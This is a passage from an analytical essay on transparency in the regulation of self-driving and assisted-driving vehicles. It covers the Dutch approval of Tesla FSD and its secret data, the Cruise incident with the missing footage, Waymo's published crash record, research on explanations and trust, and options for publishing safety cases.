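The public can't observe these error rates, so it has to judge the regulator by other signs. Some concern its independence, such as who pays for the assessment and who can influence it. Others concern how open it is about its methods, its reasons and the applications it has refused.

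Disclosure to a regulator lets experts judge the system, while public disclosure lets other people check the experts' judgment. In the Netherlands, a company gave a regulator extensive evidence that the public has not seen. In California, even the regulator said it had not received a full account.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's software

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, for use in the Netherlands. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, not an autonomous one. The driver remains responsible and may take their hands off the wheel, but must watch the road and be ready to take over at once. The case is still relevant to autonomous vehicles because the same kind of authority will approve them under similar confidentiality rules.

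The approval covered only the Netherlands, but other EU countries could choose to recognise it, and RDW applied for approval across the whole EU. RDW's reasoning therefore also matters to people in other EU countries.

RDW has published an outline of its assessment, *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. According to this document, RDW assessed the system for more than 18 months, with over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. It used data from 1.8 million km of driving with FSD in Europe, and compared test vehicles using the system with recent Teslas that did not have it. Its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. RDW also required Tesla to submit safety reports monthly instead of yearly.

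RDW has not published how it measured safety or what results it got. In *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, Kirkham and Mannes (2026) of Reuters report that RDW refused to release such details because they would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets.

The results matter because outsiders can learn little from the published totals alone. At the human crash rate that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used for comparison with Waymo, 1.8 million km would produce about 4.5 crashes, though this is only a rough guide because the rate comes from American roads. A system with half that crash rate would have about two crashes, but human drivers would have two or fewer by chance about 17% of the time. RDW may have relied on more frequent events, such as hard braking or moments when the driver had to intervene, but outsiders can't tell whether it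 did.

RDW also reported in June that nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". This is weak evidence about fatal accidents, because at the 2012 rate on German roads of one per 210 million km, ordinary drivers would cover 24 million km without a fatal accident 89% of the time. The record would be more impressive if "relevant incidents" included minor injuries, but RDW did not define the term or state whether FSD was switched on for the whole distance.

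Even the stated conclusion has changed. In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. By June, RDW was calling it "at least as safe". The change may only reflect drafting, but outsiders cannot determine which version the results support without seeing them.

### What the critics want to know

Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) sent RDW nine questions. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asks for evidence that the system improves safety beyond the automatic braking and lane-keeping that EU cars must already have. It cites American research that found no convincing evidence of such a benefit from assisted driving in general. It also asks how well the system detects a driver holding a phone, whether RDW tested it at night and in other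 countries, and how hands-off driving affects reaction times.

ETSC also asks what happens after weeks or months of use. American crash investigators had recently concluded that drivers' overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes. Overreliance is a particular problem for a comparison based on test vehicles, because the safety of a supervised system depends on the person supervising it. If trained staff drove the test vehicles, they were probably more alert than an owner after three months of trouble-free commuting.

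The critics also have reason to be wary of Tesla's own figures. Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026) explains that Tesla sent European regulators American statistics that compared FSD crashes severe enough to set off an airbag with national figures that included milder crashes. If one crash in five sets off an airbag, this comparison would make cars using FSD look five times safer than other cars even if both were equally safe. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is more than 12 years old and lacks newer safety features.

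According to Electrek, RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics". It did use Tesla's European test data, which it says it checked. Comparing new Teslas with other new Teslas also avoids the problem of old cars. RDW's comparison may well be much better than Tesla's American one. But researchers could expose the faults in the American figures because Tesla had published them, and they can't examine RDW's analysis in the same way.

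*Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, declined in June to pause or reopen the approval.

### Pressure on the regulator

Emails that Reuters obtained through public-records requests show that Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep its safety documents secret. In April 2025, Tesla asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release one of them. RDW says it withheld the information on its own initiative, to protect company secrets. Both accounts can be true, since RDW may have independently reached the same view of confidentiality law as Tesla. Regulators in six other countries, including Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refused to release their data on FSD.

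*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) summarises a second set of emails, which concern the review itself. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW that the company's leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the regulator by whether vehicle tests began that month. In April 2025, Tesla objected to a €365,000 bill for five months of work and said it would withhold payment until it received an hourly breakdown for each employee. A week later, someone at RDW invited Tesla to suggest how the regulator might reduce its effort.

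Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector travelling to watch the tests. RDW offered to observe some of them remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details".

The emails show why RDW's independence can't simply be assumed. The applicant, which pays for the review under EU rules, wanted less of it and got some concessions. This doesn't show that FSD is unsafe or that RDW skipped a necessary test, since companies dispute bills and an inspector can learn a lot from a video link. If RDW published its methods and results, other experts could check whether the remaining work was sufficient.

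### From one regulator to the next

Regulators also rely on each other. When asked why it would not immediately adopt the Dutch decision, the Czech Ministry of Transport described RDW as a highly respected body whose decisions carry great weight. It therefore planned to check for problems specific to the Czech Republic rather than repeat the tests.

That division of labour is sensible, but it means several approvals may rest on one set of tests. By December, nearly a dozen countries besides the Netherlands had approved the system, and the public could easily mistake these approvals for separate assessments. According to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*, a Tesla manager lobbied Sweden for recognition four days after the Dutch decision, before Swedish regulators had reviewed any documentation.

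Some authorities assessed the system themselves, and not all were critical. A Danish regulator wrote that the cars performed very well in Copenhagen's rush hour, according to Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology*. But Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed the software's ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). France announced in September that it would run its own tests.

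Tesla then changed the system. On 3 November, RDW approved a cut from 50% to 10% in how far the car may exceed the speed limit (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 100 km/h, the maximum fell from 150 to 110 km/h. Tesla also tightened driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The German transport minister had called the old name "misleading" (Salisbury, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*).

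EU countries are due to vote on EU-wide authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology on 15 December 2026. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France will vote in favour and has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would invalidate the national approvals. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes first.

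Critics won changes to features they could see from outside. Anyone can read a product's name or judge whether a car should drive at 150 km/h in a 100 km/h zone without seeing any test results. The evidence on crashes and driver attention has not been publicly examined in this way, so any faults in it are more likely to remain.

### Cruise and the missing footage

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet as it pulled over with her trapped underneath. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise's public statements said that a human driver had hit her first, but left out the dragging.

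Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement from another government agency. It received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver, citing the danger from the cars and misrepresentation of safety information.

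Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the whole recording to regulators but that internet problems had interrupted it in some meetings. The employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it, expecting the video to show it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

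Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal vehicle-safety regulator over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

Transparency by definition includes giving information in a form that lets the recipient understand what happened, and even on the most charitable account, Cruise did not do this. The case also shows the value of a second source, because a regulator that depends entirely on the company for its evidence may not notice when something is missing.

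### Publishing the safety record

Waymo is more open about its crash record. It publishes crash counts and mileage for the cities it serves and explains how it calculates the human figures for comparison. It also lets people download the data, so a critic who thinks a comparison is unfair can recalculate it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made its own comparison. The insurer Swiss Re also worked with Waymo on a 2024 study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in the study. Claims are a useful check because injured people and their insurers start them, so a company can't reduce the count by classifying a crash as minor. However, the study was only partly independent because Waymo employees co-wrote it.

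Outside analysts can get crash reports from the federal regulator, but they rely heavily on Waymo for the number of miles driven. If that number were 10% too high, the calculated crash rate would be about 9% too low. An auditor could check the mileage against vehicle logs without publishing where each car went.

Even an audited record doesn't reveal why Waymo thinks the cars are safe. For that, someone has to read the safety case.

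### Whether explanations improve understanding

Waymo's tables are for people who are comfortable with crash rates. Winfield and colleagues argue that, for users, transparency "both builds and calibrates confidence" by showing what a system is doing and why. There is stronger evidence that transparency builds confidence than that it calibrates confidence.

Transparency can improve understanding. In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson showed people a small wheeled robot that explored a room looking for humans. Some also saw a live display of the robot's plan, showing which parts were active. Everyone then described what the robot was doing and why.

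In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot. Those who saw the display scored about 3.4 out of 6 for the accuracy of their descriptions, and the others about 1.9. A second experiment, in which visitors to a science centre watched the robot in person, gave a similar result. The display showed the robot's real decision process, but the robot was simple, and the experiments measured understanding, not trust.

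*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a moderate positive correlation, so people tend to trust systems more when the systems are more explainable. This doesn't show that their trust was better calibrated, because explanations that raised trust equally in good and bad systems would produce the same correlation.

A better test is whether people accept a system's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) applied this test to participants who judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI and found no significant benefit from adding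 explanations.

Even an accurate view of a model's workings can make its mistakes harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see exactly how the model calculated its answer. Those who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates, but worse at correcting it when it badly overvalued an odd apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted participants, and found that pointing out the odd feature helped.

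Explanations can also lower trust. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman and colleagues put 232 people through simulated rides in which the car sometimes gave wrong explanations for its actions. Participants rated the car lower after wrong explanations, even though it drove the same way. Whether the lower ratings were justified depends on whether the same software produced the explanations and the steering.

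These experiments mostly concern short tasks with low stakes, so they can't show how trust develops over months of driving. They do suggest that publishing when a system fails, such as "this car often misses cyclists at dusk", should help a passenger more than publishing a general account of how it works.

### The words "formally verified"

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people trust a machine more when they learn that it has been formally verified. The closest evidence concerns certification labels. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. A label showing that an AI system had passed an audit increased people's trust in the system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high.

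The label "formally verified" might have a similar effect, which would be a problem if people took it to cover the whole vehicle. A proof that a car never changes mode while moving does not make the car better at recognising pedestrians. Researchers could tell one group only that the car is formally verified, tell another exactly what the proof covers, and tell a third nothing, then ask all three how likely various failures are. Calibrated participants would become more confident about mode changes but no more confident about pedestrian recognition.

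A product's name can mislead people more than any technical label. Tesla sold a system that needs constant supervision as "Full Self-Driving" and made statements that played down the need to supervise it. In a 2025 letter, NHTSA, the American vehicle-safety regulator, quoted an August 2025 statement promising an update that would "reduce the need for driver attention". Messages like these compete with careful explanations in the manual.

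### Riders and everyone else

In a survey of US drivers that the motoring organisation AAA published in February 2025, 13% said they would trust riding in a self-driving car, up from 9% the year before. About six in ten said they were afraid to ride in one.

People who live near robotaxis can be much more positive. In a July 2025 poll by GrowSF, a San Francisco political group, 67% of the city's voters supported robotaxis, compared with 44% in September 2023. The two surveys asked different questions, and someone can accept robotaxis in their city without wanting to ride in one.

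J.D. Power, a market-research company, has also repeatedly found more confidence among people who have ridden in a robotaxi than among those who haven't. This is probably partly because confident people are more willing to try one. To measure the effect of riding, a researcher could offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and survey everyone before and after.

Even if riding raises trust, it doesn't necessarily calibrate it. Twenty smooth trips show a passenger that the car brakes gently and stops at red lights, but they reveal almost nothing about its rate of serious crashes. Riders may have reached a more accurate opinion of Waymo for reasons that would have led them to the same opinion of a more dangerous car.

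### The case for publishing safety cases

Unlike a crash record, a safety case includes the argument that a system is safe and the doubts that remain. The main reason to publish it is that outsiders may find mistakes that everyone involved has missed.

The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is the best-known example of a bad safety case. One exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently produced the fleet's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with another company as independent adviser. In 2009, a public inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. Review by three organisations, all involved in the project, had failed to correct these faults. Nobody can know whether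 publication would have exposed them in time, and much of a military safety case would have to stay secret.

Publication also matters because pedestrians bear some of the risk without having agreed to it. Winfield and colleagues add that people need a basic understanding of autonomous systems to take part in debates about which ones society should accept.

### Secrecy, security and misreading

Companies object that publication would help competitors. Tesla made this argument in the United States too when it opposed the *Washington Post*'s attempt to obtain federal crash records, according to CBT News' *Tesla tries to bury the truth about Autopilot crashes*. In another case, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire response, so no public version existed.

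The argument for secrecy is strong for source code, network weights and large collections of difficult driving situations, because a competitor could learn a lot from them. It is much weaker for crashes per million kilometres, which measures how well a product works without revealing how to build it. Bad results might reduce a company's sales, but that is a reason for buyers to see them. RDW's case for secrecy seems weakest for its own test methods, because RDW designed them, not Tesla. It could describe many of them without revealing how the software works.

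Security is a better reason to withhold some details. ETSC asked for a description of how Tesla's system detects whether a driver's hands are available. A full description might teach drivers to fool the system. RDW could instead publish how often the system failed to notice a phone in the driver's hand, which would let outsiders judge its effectiveness without helping anyone evade it.

People may also misread what a company publishes. An honest safety case lists remaining risks, and reporters could present one as a scandal. If this happened often, developers might write vaguer cases and record their real doubts elsewhere. More detail doesn't necessarily help. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied 103 students whose grades an algorithm had adjusted. Among those who got a lower grade than they expected, an explanation of the procedure restored trust, but adding the raw scores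 reduced it again. Still, a drop in trust isn't always a misreading. Some of those students may have found good reasons to doubt their grades.

Other regulators show that secrecy and complete publication are not the only choices. The European Medicines Agency publishes an assessment of each medicine it evaluates after removing commercially confidential information. In Britain, companies proposing new nuclear reactor designs have published their safety cases without the sensitive parts, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes its own assessments of them. Regulators of autonomous vehicles could adopt several such measures:

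| Measure | What the public would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome data | Crashes and mileage, with the method of comparison | Arrives only after people have been exposed to the risk |
| Redacted safety case | Claims, arguments and summaries of evidence | The company may remove the weakest part |
| Regulator's assessment report | Tests, pass marks, results and reasons | A regulator may not expose its own mistakes |
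| Independent review | The reviewers' names, access and conclusions | People have to trust the reviewers |
| Published specification | The properties proved and the assumptions behind them | Covers only what somebody has proved |

A redacted case works better if someone other than the company approves the redactions. The regulator could publish a reason for each one, so that readers know whether they are missing a page of source code or the results of the night-time tests. Independent reviewers could see the full case under a confidentiality agreement. They would be more credible if the company did not choose them and could not veto their report, even if it paid for their work through a common fund.

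With formal verification, a company could also publish a theorem about its software while keeping the code secret, and a trusted body could rerun the proof. Cryptographers are working on ways to do without that body. *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) presents a method for convincing someone that a theorem has a valid proof in Lean without revealing the proof. Applying this to a vehicle would also require a way to show that the secret program in the theorem is the one installed in the car. The public would still need people it trusts to explain what the theorem means.

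RDW could answer most of ETSC's questions with existing techniques. It could publish the number of crashes and driver interventions in each group of vehicles, the distance each group drove, who was driving, and how often the system failed to detect an inattentive driver. Other researchers could then check whether the figures support "safer than", "at least as safe as" or neither.
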